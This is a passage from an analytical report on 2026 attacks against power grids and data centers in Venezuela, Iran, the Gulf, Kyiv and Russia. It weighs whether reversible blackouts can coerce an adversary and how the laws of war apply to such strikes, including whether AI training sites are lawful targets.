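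A cyberattack can become much less reversible if the hackers lose their access, perhaps because the victim has disconnected the equipment, and can no longer send the command that would restore power. Erasing software that operators need can also make the attack harder to reverse. RUSI describes how a Russian military hacking unit combined a power disruption in Ukraine with missile strikes in 2022 and then used data-destroying software to make the damage worse. Some cyberattacks break machinery, as the US-Israeli operation known as Stuxnet did to Iran's uranium centrifuges, and an attacker can rarely undo that damage remotely.

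Experts disagree about whether Venezuela's old equipment made its grid an easy target. Montgomery called the network "poorly defended, underfunded, under-resourced", while Daniel told Axios that old technology can be harder to break into remotely. RUSI points out that even if a decayed grid is easy to disrupt, the effects are hard to predict and contain.

Venezuela gets roughly 70 to 80 percent of its electricity from the Guri dam. In 2019, Venezuela had a blackout across at least 18 states, which most experts trace to a fire on the lines from Guri to Caracas. Power took days to return, and 26 people reportedly died, including six children, as hospitals struggled to keep equipment running. If hackers caused a similar collapse by opening the wrong breakers on such a grid, closing them would not be enough to restore power. Engineers would first have to restart power plants without electricity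 from the grid, which is called a black start.

### An intruder who may still be there

Serbian crews could inspect a switchyard and see whether they had removed the threads. After a cyberattack, engineers can search computers and replace equipment, but failing to find an intruder doesn't prove that the intruder has gone.

RUSI thinks the United States almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks before the raid, at least for spying. It suggests that continued access might be as valuable as the outage, because the United States could use it to watch the government that remained. Since the attacker has this reason to stay, the victim has reason to doubt any claim that it has left.

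Restoring the power remotely would make the doubt worse, because it would show that the attacker still controlled the switches. Coercion requires a credible threat, and this demonstration would support it by leading the victim to expect another blackout at any time. It would do much less to assure the victim that compliance will end the danger. The attacker could keep its promise for years, and the victim would still not know whether someone had access to the control system.

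The attacker could try to prove its restraint by explaining exactly what it did, but RUSI points out that adversaries learn from disclosed methods and that access is harder to keep once an operation becomes public. Cyber Command therefore has good reason to stay quiet, even if a president wants to publicize the operation. So in the Caracas case, the claim of precision came from anonymous officials talking to an American newspaper. By then, Corpoelec had published its own account, which called the attack "vile" and accused the United States of intentionally depriving the population of essential services.

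The Venezuelan government had just lost its president and would probably have written something similar anyway. But nobody had given it evidence that the attackers had shown restraint, and it had video of a wrecked control room. If the hackers did spare most of the grid, the shooting obscured that fact.

Secrecy can also lead a victim to blame an attacker for outages the attacker did not cause. Maduro called the 2019 blackout an American "electromagnetic attack", without evidence. After January 2026, Venezuelan officials would have better grounds for suspecting hackers, even when a transformer failed from neglect.

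Experts disagree on whether an investigation could establish what happened in Caracas. Goodin expects that a real intrusion would have left ample evidence for independent specialists. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told Axios that an answer would take a lot of data that Corpoelec might not have. Many poorly funded utilities would have the same problem, so the victim of an attack might be unable to confirm that the attacker showed restraint, even if the attacker wanted that confirmed.

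A cyberattack may signal restraint better when everyone can see the harsher option the attacker rejected. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off a strike on Iranian targets, and Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian intelligence systems instead. RUSI says observers regarded this as measured retaliation. They could compare it with the canceled strike. In Caracas, the supposed hacking accompanied the bombing rather than replacing it.

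### What the darkness was for

The power cut in Caracas was part of a raid that used about 150 aircraft to remove Maduro, Venezuela's head of government. The power cut was meant to help American forces reach him, and he could not have ended it by accepting a demand. In Schelling's terms it was brute force, so it provides little evidence about whether a reversible blackout can coerce anyone.

American aims in Venezuela are hard to describe as limited, even if the power came back quickly. The United States captured Maduro and then bargained over the country's main export. Three days after the raid, Trump announced that Venezuela would turn over up to 50 million barrels of oil, to be sold at the market price, while the state oil company said it was still negotiating. The United States did stop short of conquering Venezuela or dismantling its whole government, and Trump agreed to deal with Maduro's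 vice president, Delcy Rodríguez.

A government therefore cannot infer modest aims from a short blackout. Raiders may need darkness for only an hour or two, and an attacker who expects to work with the next government has reason to leave the grid usable, as the United States did before it occupied Iraq in 2003. For the first few minutes, people without power might be unable to tell a blackout meant as a warning from one meant to cover a raid.

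During Trump's first term, the United States had also tried hacking Venezuela without a raid. *The Cyber Regime Change Pipe Dream* (Uren, 2025) describes how the CIA disabled the computer network of Maduro's intelligence service and Cyber Command interrupted the satellite communications of Russian mercenaries sent to protect him. Both operations worked technically, but Maduro stayed in power until the raid.

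## Iran, 2026: threats against power plants and the case for a temporary cut

Eight weeks after the Caracas raid, the United States went to war with Iran, and this time President Trump threatened the power supply to back a demand. On March 21, 2026, he gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, or the United States would "obliterate" its power plants, "starting with the biggest one first." A journalist and a retired military lawyer soon raised the possibility of turning the power off instead, without destroying the plants.

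### Deadlines and ceasefires

The war had begun on February 28 with American and Israeli air strikes, after talks on Iran's nuclear program stalled. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region, and its attacks on merchant ships effectively closed the strait. On March 23, Trump announced talks with Iran and postponed the strikes on power plants for five days, according to *USA/Iran*, an Amnesty International statement condemning the threats from both sides. Iran's Foreign Ministry denied there were any talks.

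The five days ran out on March 28, but by April 6 Trump had moved the deadline to 8 p.m. on April 7. He told reporters that if the strait stayed closed, Iran would have no bridges and no power plants, which he described as "Stone Ages." On the morning of April 7, he said that "a whole civilization will die tonight." Later that day, Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire.

The timing suggests the threat may have helped, but Iran had also been through almost six weeks of bombing, and whatever it conceded did not last. Talks in Islamabad on April 11 ended without agreement, and two days later the United States began a naval blockade. In July the two countries were still fighting over the strait.

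The offer to spare the power plants was also less clear than Trump made it sound, because the bombing was already damaging the power system. By April 5, Iran's state power company, Tavanir, had recorded 1,900 strikes on the electricity sector, Trend reported. Many were probably side effects of attacks on other targets, since the damage was mostly in Tehran province and Tavanir said no outage lasted more than an hour. Parts of Tehran lost power on March 29 just after Israel bombed missile factories and storage sites in the city, Fortune (2026) reported. But power plants with about 7,000 megawatts of capacity also suffered damage before the April ceasefire. Tavanir's figures don't show how much of that damage came after Trump's postponement.

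A second ceasefire, agreed on June 17, had collapsed by mid-July. Trump told Fox News, "Next week comes the power plants," according to Naharnet's *Trump threatens to hit Iran power plants next week if no deal* (2026). He said he would knock out all of them unless Iran negotiated. On July 17, two days after that report, Iran's Energy Ministry asked people in the southern provinces to switch off their air conditioners at peak hours because of extreme heat and "attacks on power infrastructure."

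*Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity* (2026), an Associated Press story in The New Indian Express, describes this as Iran's first such acknowledgment. That can be true only of the July campaign, because Tavanir had been publishing counts of strikes since the spring. The ministry did not say whether the attacks had hit power plants, transmission lines or something else, so it is unclear whether the United States had begun to carry out Trump's threat early or had hit smaller equipment.

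A week later, Trump said that each time Iran shot at a ship in the strait, the United States would destroy "ONE BRIDGE OR POWER PLANT", including ones in or near Tehran. Human Rights Watch (2026) dates this statement to July 23, but Channels Television's *Trump Vows Tit-For-Tat Strikes On Iran Power Plants* (2026) reported a threat of this kind on July 22.

In late November, the blockade was still in place and Trump was threatening new strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks failed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail*.

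### What the 4,200 megawatts cover

Accounts of the war often report that it reduced Iran's generating capacity by 4,200 megawatts. That figure comes from Tavanir and is one of several that Iranian officials gave during 2026.

| Reported | Capacity | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 23 | About 4,700 MW | Damage at plants supplying petrochemical and other factories |
| June 7 | 7,000 MW damaged, of which 2,500 MW restored and 4,500 MW severely damaged | All power plants damaged between February 28 and April 7 |
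| July 13 | About 4,200 MW | Capacity knocked offline since the war began |
| August 26 | 4,200 MW | Capacity lost in the war, at both state and private plants |

The 4,200 megawatts was most likely the capacity still out of use in early summer, after crews had restored the less damaged plants. The Yeshiva World's *Iran’s Power Grid Under Heavy Strain After War Damage, Heat Wave* (2026) reported the figure four days before the Energy Ministry acknowledged the attacks in the south, so the figure probably excludes them. The energy minister, Abbas Aliabadi, was still using the same number in late August, which suggests that the July strikes did not destroy much more generating capacity, unless he was repeating an old estimate.

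Much of the loss was probably at factory-owned power stations. *Iran works to secure power supply for petrochemical plants* (Baghishov, 2026) reports that these stations accounted for the 4,700 megawatts in the May figure, and that the factories were drawing 1,200 to 1,300 megawatts from the national grid instead. The petrochemical complex at Mahshahr, which used to supply the grid, began drawing power from it. Households therefore lost power indirectly, because they had to share the remaining supply with industry.

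The war damage added to a much larger power shortage. The 4,200 megawatts damaged in the war are only about 4 percent of Iran's nominal capacity, which exceeds 100,000 megawatts. CTech puts the shortfall Iran would have faced anyway at 13,640 megawatts, more than three times as much. Officials had a motive to blame the war for blackouts that years of underinvestment had done much to cause. In April, when officials wanted to show that the bombing had failed, Aliabadi had said the grid was stable and had spare capacity.

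Repairs were fairly quick at first and then slowed. In May, Tavanir expected to need six months in total to restore the factories' power stations. By August the state-owned plants were running again, but Aliabadi did not expect all the private ones back until the summer of 2027, according to Vesti.az's *Война лишила Иран 4200 МВт электрогенерирующих мощностей* (2026). Tavanir estimated the damage to the grid and its equipment at about $332 million, which may leave out the power plants. Ukraine's power system lost far more, $12 billion, in its first winter of attacks.

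By November, the worst shortage was of fuel. Iran makes 86 percent of its electricity from natural gas, and the air strikes had damaged four gas processing facilities. Those at the South Pars gas field, bombed in March, were still not fully repaired eight months later, according to The National's *Iran's President works in dimly lit office as power cuts imposed* (2026). On November 22, Tavanir began cutting power in large cities for about two hours every other day, and planned to extend the cuts nationwide on December 1. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran grapples with deepening energy crisis amid war deadlock* reports that, according to one member of parliament, 600,000 people had lost their jobs in six months because of electricity shortages.

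Iran had rationed electricity in earlier years too, so the strikes are only part of the cause. But the damage to the gas supply shows that sparing turbines may achieve little. A power plant without fuel produces no electricity, even if its generator hall is intact and its switchyard has been cleared.

### The blackout bomb that no official proposed

When Trump said on April 6 that the whole of Iran "can be taken out in one night," some people online feared he meant a nuclear attack. In *Trump threatens to 'take out' all of Iran in one night*, a Fortune article published that afternoon, Roytburg (2026) thought Trump more likely meant the electrical grid. Roytburg pointed out that the United States had filament bombs, which could disable the grid without lasting damage to Iran's economy.

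Roytburg quotes no official who endorsed the idea, and Trump had instead promised to "obliterate" power plants and leave Iran with none. The article also repeats the doubtful 85 percent figure for the filament warheads used on Iraq in 1991.

A filament attack would have been harder in Iran than in Serbia, where five transformer yards were enough to black out 70 percent of the country. Iran has between 2,000 and 5,000 large and medium substations, according to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad. Its largest power plant produces about 2,900 megawatts, L'Orient Today reports, so hitting "the biggest one first" would have removed about 3 percent of capacity. American analysts thought losing as few as three plants at once would have shut down Iraq's grid in 1991, but Iran's three largest plants account for only about 7 percent of its capacity.

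On the other hand, a grid with no reserves is easier to push into a cascade of failures. Iraq in 1991 could generate almost twice the power it needed, while Iran could not meet its demand in the summer of 2026. Nobody outside the Iranian power company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how many yards an attacker would have to hit on a hot afternoon to start a cascade.

Even a successful attack might have been a poor signal. By July, Tavanir was publishing rolling blackout schedules two days in advance, and Tehran residents complained that the power often failed without proper notice. Serbian crews cleared the fibers from the second attack in four hours. An outage of that length would hardly have stood out in Tehran unless it covered the whole country, and people might reasonably have blamed the power company.

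On November 16, the Russian news site Lenta.ru published an article about a photograph of thin fibers on a high-voltage line, supposedly taken in Khuzestan, a province in southwestern Iran. The headline announced that traces of the American "blackout bomb" had turned up in Iran, implying that the United States had used the weapon after all. The article itself said only that the fibers might indicate the use of the CBU-94/B, the bomb dropped on Serbia, and it discussed the consequences of such an attack as a hypothetical.

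The source was a single Telegram channel, Voennaya Khronika ("Military Chronicle"). In January, a month before the war, the same channel had suggested that the United States might follow a "Yugoslav scenario" against Iran's power system, so it had an interest in seeing that prediction confirmed. Lenta.ru does not date the photograph, name a substation, or cite an outage, an engineer or an Iranian official. When Tavanir's head, Mohammad Allahdad, announced rationing on November 21, he attributed it to the fuel supply.

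The allegation remains unconfirmed. If anyone has kept a strand, it would be easy to test, because the threads dropped on Serbia were aluminum-coated glass, which would be unusual on a power line. Iran's government would also have had good reason to show such threads to reporters, as Iraq did in 1991. Until someone produces a sample, the photograph is weak evidence that a filament attack took place and no evidence of what one would do to Iran's grid.

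### Iran's promise to answer in kind

Iran answered the March ultimatum by threatening more targets than Trump had. It threatened the power plants of "the occupying regime," its usual term for Israel, and those of neighboring countries that supply American bases. It also threatened any economic, industrial or energy infrastructure in the region in which Americans held shares. In July the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, wrote that if Iran's security was not ensured, "no infrastructure will be safe."

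Much of the damage from this retaliation would have fallen on the Gulf states, which had not made the threat. They depend on desalination plants for drinking water, and an Iranian drone had already damaged one in Bahrain on March 8, though without interrupting supplies. Iran also struck data centers in the Gulf during the war, so its promise to retaliate was believable. Even if the United States had used only filaments to cut power temporarily, Iran might have responded with missiles and drones that wrecked turbines in Kuwait.

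None of this shows how Iran would have responded to a cut it knew was temporary. Its March threat was conditional on Trump carrying out his threat to destroy the plants. But some officials' remarks about the actual strikes are relevant. Mostafa Rajabi Mashhadi, the deputy energy minister who ran Tavanir during the spring, reported that the attacks had hit more than 2,000 points in the electricity network and killed 12 power workers. According to The Express Tribune's *Over 2,000 sites targeted in US-Israeli attacks on Iran’s power infrastructure* (2026), he said that "attacking electricity infrastructure is an attack on the people," but also that most outages had ended in less than an hour.

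Mashhadi evidently knew short outages from long ones, but did not think the short ones made the attackers less hostile. He credited his repair crews with the quick recovery. Aliabadi went further in August, saying that even a full-scale American attack could not bring down the grid, according to Press TV's *Energy minister* (2026). When Trump threatened the power plants in the spring, civilians formed human chains around them, which Aliabadi praised.

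Iran's government made these statements publicly, during a war, about explosive strikes that had killed people. Its leaders may have judged the damage more calmly in private. Still, an attacker who hopes to get credit for keeping a blackout short has to expect the victim's government to claim that credit for itself.

On November 21, President Masoud Pezeshkian told a meeting of investors and producers that Iran faced "a tougher and silent economic war than the one fought with missiles." He was contrasting economic war with missile attacks, so he was probably thinking of the blockade and the shortages at least as much as of any strike on the grid. But he also said that day that American and Israeli strikes on energy facilities had made the winter's problems worse.

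Trump's statements had also made it difficult for Iran to see a blackout as a limited attack. Filaments dropped on the evening of April 7 would have landed hours after he predicted the death of a civilization. On April 6, when reporters asked whether international law prohibited strikes on power plants, he had replied that Iranians "would be willing to suffer that in order to have freedom." Iran's government could reasonably have taken a blackout as the start of an attempt to overthrow it.

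### When a power plant is a lawful target

Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, argued in March that the United States could lawfully attack Iran's power plants. *Two distinct reasons striking Iran’s power plants is lawful*, a post on his blog, Lawfire, bases one argument on the ordinary rules of targeting and another on the law of reprisal.

Dunlap thinks Iran's power plants can be military objectives because its armed forces use the same grid as civilians. His evidence is mostly an analogy to the United States. In 2020 the RAND Corporation found that military bases there get most of their electricity from the commercial grid and increasingly depend on it, and Dunlap sees no reason why Iranian forces should be different.

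RAND's finding usefully corrects Griffith's point that armed forces use little of a country's electricity, because a base can use a tiny share of that electricity and still need it badly. But the finding doesn't show which Iranian plant supplies which headquarters, or how long the generators there would last.

Dunlap also cites a report from the American military command for the region that Iran was launching drones and missiles from crowded parts of Dezful, Isfahan and Shiraz. He suggests that cutting power to such areas could hamper the launches with less danger to residents than bombing would pose. This is probably his best argument that attacking electricity can be humane, but it is weaker as an argument for military advantage, because a drone launched from a truck doesn't need the grid.

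The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* has no intermediate category for dual-use objects. A power plant is either a military objective or not, and its civilian customers count only when the attacker weighs the expected harm. Dunlap accepts that an attacker should spare any separable part of a grid that serves only civilians. He concedes that he can hardly imagine a target in Iran's grid whose loss would affect only the armed forces and the industries that support them.

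That concession makes the weighing of civilian harm decisive and a threat against "all their power plants" hard to defend. The UN monitors in Ukraine insisted that an attacker assess each plant separately, and even Dunlap writes only that the law might justify attacks on "some or even many" of Iran's power plants.

### Attacking what pays for the war

Dunlap argues that the United States could attack even power plants that supply no military base if they support "war-sustaining" enterprises, meaning businesses whose money or supplies keep a war going. This category appears in the American manual but not in the 1977 protocol, and Dunlap acknowledges that it is controversial. He applies it to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with its own construction, energy, banking and telecommunications companies. One expert he cites estimates that the Corps controls about half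 the economy.

Dunlap says objections to the category have faded since Ukraine began attacking the oil facilities that fund Russia's war. Those strikes have made the practice more familiar. But an oil terminal earns money directly for a government, while a power station sells electricity to everyone, including a Guard-owned bank and a neighborhood bakery.

If half of a country's economy is war-sustaining, and the grid supplies all of it, then the category excludes almost nothing. Using it to justify a blackout also undermines any claim to limited aims, because a government that cites the enemy's revenue confirms the enemy's suspicion that it means to hurt their economy. An attacker who wanted Iran to see the cut as limited would have done better to rely on the narrower argument about military bases, even if it covered fewer plants.

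### Harm that arrives later

Amnesty International accepts that a power plant can sometimes be a military target. But it says Iran's plants meet the basic needs of tens of millions of people, so attacking them would cause disproportionate harm and could be a war crime. It describes water pumps stopping, disease spreading, hospitals losing power and food distribution breaking down.

The two sides disagree mostly about which of these harms an attacker has to count. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, wants attackers to include reverberating effects. Under the American manual, attackers must count deaths expected "very soon after the attack," such as those in a hospital that loses power, but not remote harms, on the grounds that these are hard to predict and that the government in control of the population is primarily responsible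 for protecting it.

The first reason was more persuasive before planners learned from the 1991 bombing of Iraq what a long blackout does to a water supply. The second has some force because Iran's government had neglected its grid for years, but a government can't use electricity to protect people once its enemy has cut the power.

Amnesty's argument also has a gap, because it treats all attacks on Iran's power plants as disproportionate, regardless of which plants are hit or how long the outage lasts. Amnesty was responding to a threat to black out the whole country. A four-hour outage would stop some ventilators but would be unlikely to start an epidemic. An opponent of briefly shutting down a few plants would therefore have to show that the immediate deaths alone were excessive.

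Dunlap's account of what the attack would gain is also open to question. He includes reopening the strait, whose closure he says could cause fuel shortages and possibly famine abroad. Those are serious harms, but the law requires a "concrete and direct" military advantage. A blackout in Tehran could reopen the strait only by persuading Iran's leaders to change their minds, which makes it coercion in Schelling's sense.

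Trump's handling of the deadlines strengthens this objection. He postponed the strikes when talks seemed to be going well, and Amnesty complained that he should have based the decision on the law instead of the negotiations. Commanders may decline to attack a lawful target for any reason, so the postponement doesn't prove that the plants were unlawful targets. But it suggests that Trump valued them mainly as leverage in the talks.

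### Reprisals

Dunlap's second argument, reprisal, would apply even if the plants were civilian objects. A reprisal is an act that would normally violate the law of war, committed by a state to make its enemy stop violating that law. Iran had attacked neutral merchant ships, and the UN Security Council had condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbors, including attacks on residential areas.

Russia can't use this argument in Ukraine, because it has joined the 1977 protocol, which bans such reprisals. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it. The United States also denies that the ban binds states that never accepted it. In 1987 Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, explained that the fear of retaliation in kind had historically been the main reason states obeyed the law of war. The ICRC sees a trend toward outlawing reprisals but concedes that some remain lawful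 under strict conditions.

Those conditions include a serious prior violation, a warning, the failure of other means, and a response proportionate to the violation. In March, Dunlap thought a case could be made that Iran's conduct met them. In April, after talks had resumed, he wrote in Lawfire's *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran’s electrical grid* that reprisals were not justified for the moment. He added that no reprisal aimed at the death of a whole civilization could ever be lawful.

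Trump's July threat to hit one bridge or power plant for each attack on a ship looks like a reprisal, since it has a stated violation and a fixed response. It probably fails the test of proportion because it applied whenever Iran shot at a ship, even if the shot missed, so a city could have lost its power plant over a drone that fell into the sea.

A temporary cut would fit the theory of reprisals much better than destroying power plants would. A reprisal has to end when the enemy returns to obeying the law, and an attacker can restore a city's power at that point if its turbines are still intact. The danger is that both sides can justify attacks as reprisals. Iran also presented its threats against the Gulf's power plants as responses to an American wrong, and it could have cited the same rule that Dunlap did.

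### Whether the law requires the gentler weapon

In his April post, Dunlap recommends that targeting officers consider cutting off a plant's electricity without destroying its ability to generate. He suggests that a cyberattack might shut the plant down. Otherwise, aircraft could strike transformers, substations, high-voltage lines and pylons, which would make the plant useless in the near term but avoid "permanent loss of generation capacity." He thinks this would matter most at Iran's one nuclear plant, where damage to the reactor could release radiation.

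This is close to what the planners of 1991 intended for Iraq, and it has the same weakness. Dunlap calls these parts "hard to replace," so a plant that lost its transformers might stay useless long after the strait had reopened, even if the rest of the plant was intact. Cutting a few lines would be much easier to reverse. Filaments would fit his argument better than bombing transformers, as long as the arcs did not set the transformers on fire.

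Dunlap writes that officers "should consider" the milder method, but does not say they must use it. The 1977 protocol requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, when choosing weapons and methods, to minimize incidental harm to civilians. Dunlap also accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. If a commander has filaments available and they would bring the same military advantage as bombs, it is therefore hard to see how choosing bombs could be lawful.

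But a commander could often argue that the two weapons do not offer the same advantage. Filaments might shut down a radar for one night, while destroying a switchyard could shut down an arms factory for a year. The duty to choose the less destructive weapon is therefore strongest when the attacker needs only a short outage, as the raiders in Caracas did, and weakest when the attacker wants to wear down an economy.

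How much the duty demands also depends on the dispute over reverberating effects. The main humanitarian benefit of filaments is that water pumps restart before people fall ill. If the law counts only deaths that come very soon after an attack, most of that benefit doesn't count. Sparing the transformers counts for little either, because once they are military objectives, destroying them is not civilian damage. On the American view, then, the legal calculation is nearly the same whether a commander burns out a city's transformers or short-circuits them for an afternoon. On the ICRC's view, the months of bad water that would follow count against burning them out.

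## Data centers attacked in 2026: the Gulf, Kyiv and Russia

Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the Gulf with drones on March 1, 2026, the second day of its war with the United States and Israel. Russia struck data centers in Kyiv in September, and Ukraine struck Russian ones in October. A conservative count had reached 27 attacks by October 17, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), a post by CEOBS, which studies how wars affect the environment.

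These attacks are the closest available precedents for cutting power to an AI data center, because the attackers gave public reasons for hitting data centers and the owners had to tell customers how much they could recover. But none of them shows the effects of a power cut alone, since the attackers used explosives, in open wars, and mostly hit cloud services, which store data and run apps and websites for other companies.

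### Amazon in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its data centers into regions. Each region has at least three physically separate zones within 100 kilometers of one another. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, explained the design to Chan (2026) in *Iran’s revenge*. If one data center fails, others in its zone take over, but losing several at once could leave too little capacity to handle the work.

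Drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly. Another drone landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck one Emirati zone and caused sparks and a fire. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department then shut off the power supply and the backup generators while it fought the fire, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn them back on.

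The attack led firefighters to cut the power. AWS initially expected to reconnect the zone within several hours. By the next morning, it expected this to take at least a day because crews had to repair the building and its cooling and power systems. AWS later said that the strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted power delivery, and that in some cases the firefighting had caused water damage.

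In Bahrain, where the drone had missed or been aimed at something else, the immediate problem was a power outage, though the blast had also physically damaged the infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that engineers were still trying to restore power to the affected zone and could give no date.

About 60 AWS services failed in the region. The National (2026) reported that customers of several Emirati banks, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, had trouble with mobile apps and phone banking. Companies that could move their work elsewhere recovered quickly. The business news site EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing app Careem and the delivery app Talabat were soon running again, while Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down. EnterpriseAM had to move its own website and restore missing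 data by hand.

The disruption that looked local and limited on March 3 stayed that way for the internet as a whole but got worse for the data centers. On April 1, Iranian missiles started fires at the headquarters of the Bahraini telecom company Batelco, which hosts AWS equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026). A second Bahraini zone failed that month, and the whole region went offline.

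AWS announced on September 15 that some of the data was permanently lost. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS could not restore anything held only in the Bahrain region or only in the Emirati zone that had caught fire first. AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones. The Council on Foreign Relations' October analysis, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, describes the lost data as held at two facilities, which understates the loss because in Bahrain it covered a whole region.

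Bahrain therefore lost more than the UAE, although its data center had only a near miss in March. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its backup design could withstand. Spare capacity in another zone protects customers against one attack, but not if the attacker hits that zone too a month later.

Most customers had moved by then, using backups or copying data they could still reach. AWS does not appear to have said how much of the permanent loss came from fire, water or the loss of power. Its first estimate of several hours suggests it did not expect switching off the power alone to do lasting harm, but it made the estimate before anyone could have fully inspected the damage.

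In July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps announced it had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS did not confirm the strike on its public dashboard. Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware, saw no effect on Amazon's services, because the customers had already left.

### What Iran said it was attacking

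Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, argues that an attacker has to establish that role before attacking. The Intercept (2026) paraphrases the stated aim as to *highlight* the role, which makes more sense as a motive but is open to the same objection.

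*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Guard Corps also said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Amazon does support it, as one of four companies that share a large Pentagon cloud contract. That gave Iran a case against the company, but the legality of the strikes depends on the buildings themselves. Nobody has produced public evidence that these buildings did military work, and US rules generally require contractors to keep the Pentagon's data in the United States or on its bases.

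Some analysts doubt that military use was the main reason for the strikes. A researcher at Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may have been punishing the UAE for its ties to the United States. The Modern War Institute at West Point thinks the strikes served several purposes, including punishing American companies that matter to the US economy.

Iran's later statements fit these readings better than its first one. In April, the Guard Corps claimed strikes on Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai, calling them a response "to the killing of Iranians" but also speaking of disabling a "terror machine," according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). It described the July strike as retaliation for an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power plant. By then Iran was treating Amazon's buildings as targets to hit in response to American attacks.

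Amazon mostly described the attacks as it would any other outage. It listed the damaged zones, advised customers to move, and wrote of "physical impacts" to its infrastructure. Amazon had reason to sound calm because it wanted to keep its customers, so its tone is weak evidence of how the American or Gulf governments understood the strikes.

The legal argument would matter more for a data center that trains AI. The American military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model to speed up its air strikes on Iran, and Anthropic built Claude partly with chips in an Amazon data center in Indiana. The Intercept asked whether that made the Indiana site equivalent to a bomb factory. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, answered that the site could be a target if, at the time of the attack, it was still training a model that the armed forces were using, but that past training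 is not enough. Just Security agrees about past training but accepts planned military use as a reason to treat a site as a target. A state that wanted to stop a rival's next model would therefore need good evidence that the rival meant it for military use.

The ICRC holds that attackers must also count harm to the civilian part of a shared building. Just Security argues that, on this view, an attacker who could cut off the enemy's access to its data by hacking should do that instead of bombing. Cutting the power would also spare the building, but it would stop the bank's servers along with the army's.

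### Kyiv in September

Ukrainian government data centers were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022, according to Microsoft. Ukraine responded by moving its core government systems to American cloud providers within months, and its largest bank reportedly did the same. So when Russia began striking commercial data centers in Kyiv in September 2026, the state's most important data was mostly out of reach.

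| Date | Site | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About September 17 | De Novo | Unclear |
| September 23 | Equipment of the internet providers Pavutyna and UTELS | Internet problems for about 100,000 households |
| September 25 | Datagroup | Four people killed; services continued from backup sites |
| September 26 | Cosmonova | Center shut down; several television channels interrupted |
| September 27 (date announced) | Omega Telecom and Kyivstar | Russia claimed it had disrupted military internet access |
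| September 29 (overnight) | Bi-mobile and Parkovyi | Unclear |
| September 30 (overnight) | De Novo again | Unclear |

The last three rows are based on announcements by Russia's Defense Ministry, but more information is available about the other strikes. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that the drone on September 25 hit a business center, tearing up the facade and shattering windows. Three of the dead were in a parking lot outside. Datagroup said its customers' data was safe. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that Cosmonova, hit the next day in another office building, had to shut down.

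Nobody has reported a permanent loss of data in Kyiv on the scale of Amazon's, though there is little information about the smaller providers. Some companies moved data from damaged servers to facilities abroad.

Russia seems to have aimed at the buildings and their network equipment. On the same night that it hit Bi-mobile and Parkovyi, it also hit an electrical substation, but the substation was in the Odesa region and supplied ports, according to Xinhua's *Russia strikes 2 Kiev data centers, missile depot in overnight attack* (2026). After four winters of attacks on the grid, the owners of Kyiv's data centers had every reason to have generators, so an attacker in 2026 could not count on a blackout to take the data centers offline.

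Russia's Defense Ministry described every target as military. It said Omega Telecom and Kyivstar provided fast internet to Ukraine's armed forces, whose members now faced an involuntary "digital detox," according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). In Sputnik's *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), Russian military commentator Yan Gagin said De Novo processed intelligence and ranked targets for strikes on Russia. Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026) reported that when Russia hit De Novo again, the ministry called it one of the main points for exchanging internet traffic in the armed forces' interests. Both descriptions of De Novo could be true, but the Russian state owns Sputnik, and a traffic exchange serves everyone in the city.

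The ministry's argument has some basis, since soldiers do use commercial internet providers, but the reported results don't support it. On September 25 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cited Ukrainian officials who saw no sign of damage to military or state communications. Those officials would have been reluctant to admit such damage, but the civilian effects are much better documented. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said that the strikes had disrupted access to air raid warnings on phones, so they could have led to deaths in later attacks.

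Zelenskyy did not accept that the targets were military. He listed American businesses, data centers and internet providers, and wrote that "for Russia, all ordinary life is simply a target." He presented the strikes as an escalation and asked other governments to respond.

### Yandex and Sberbank in October

Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex, which provides much of Russia's internet, including search, email, maps, taxis, payments and cloud hosting for more than 50,000 businesses. Ukrainian drones hit three of the company's six large data centers in four days.

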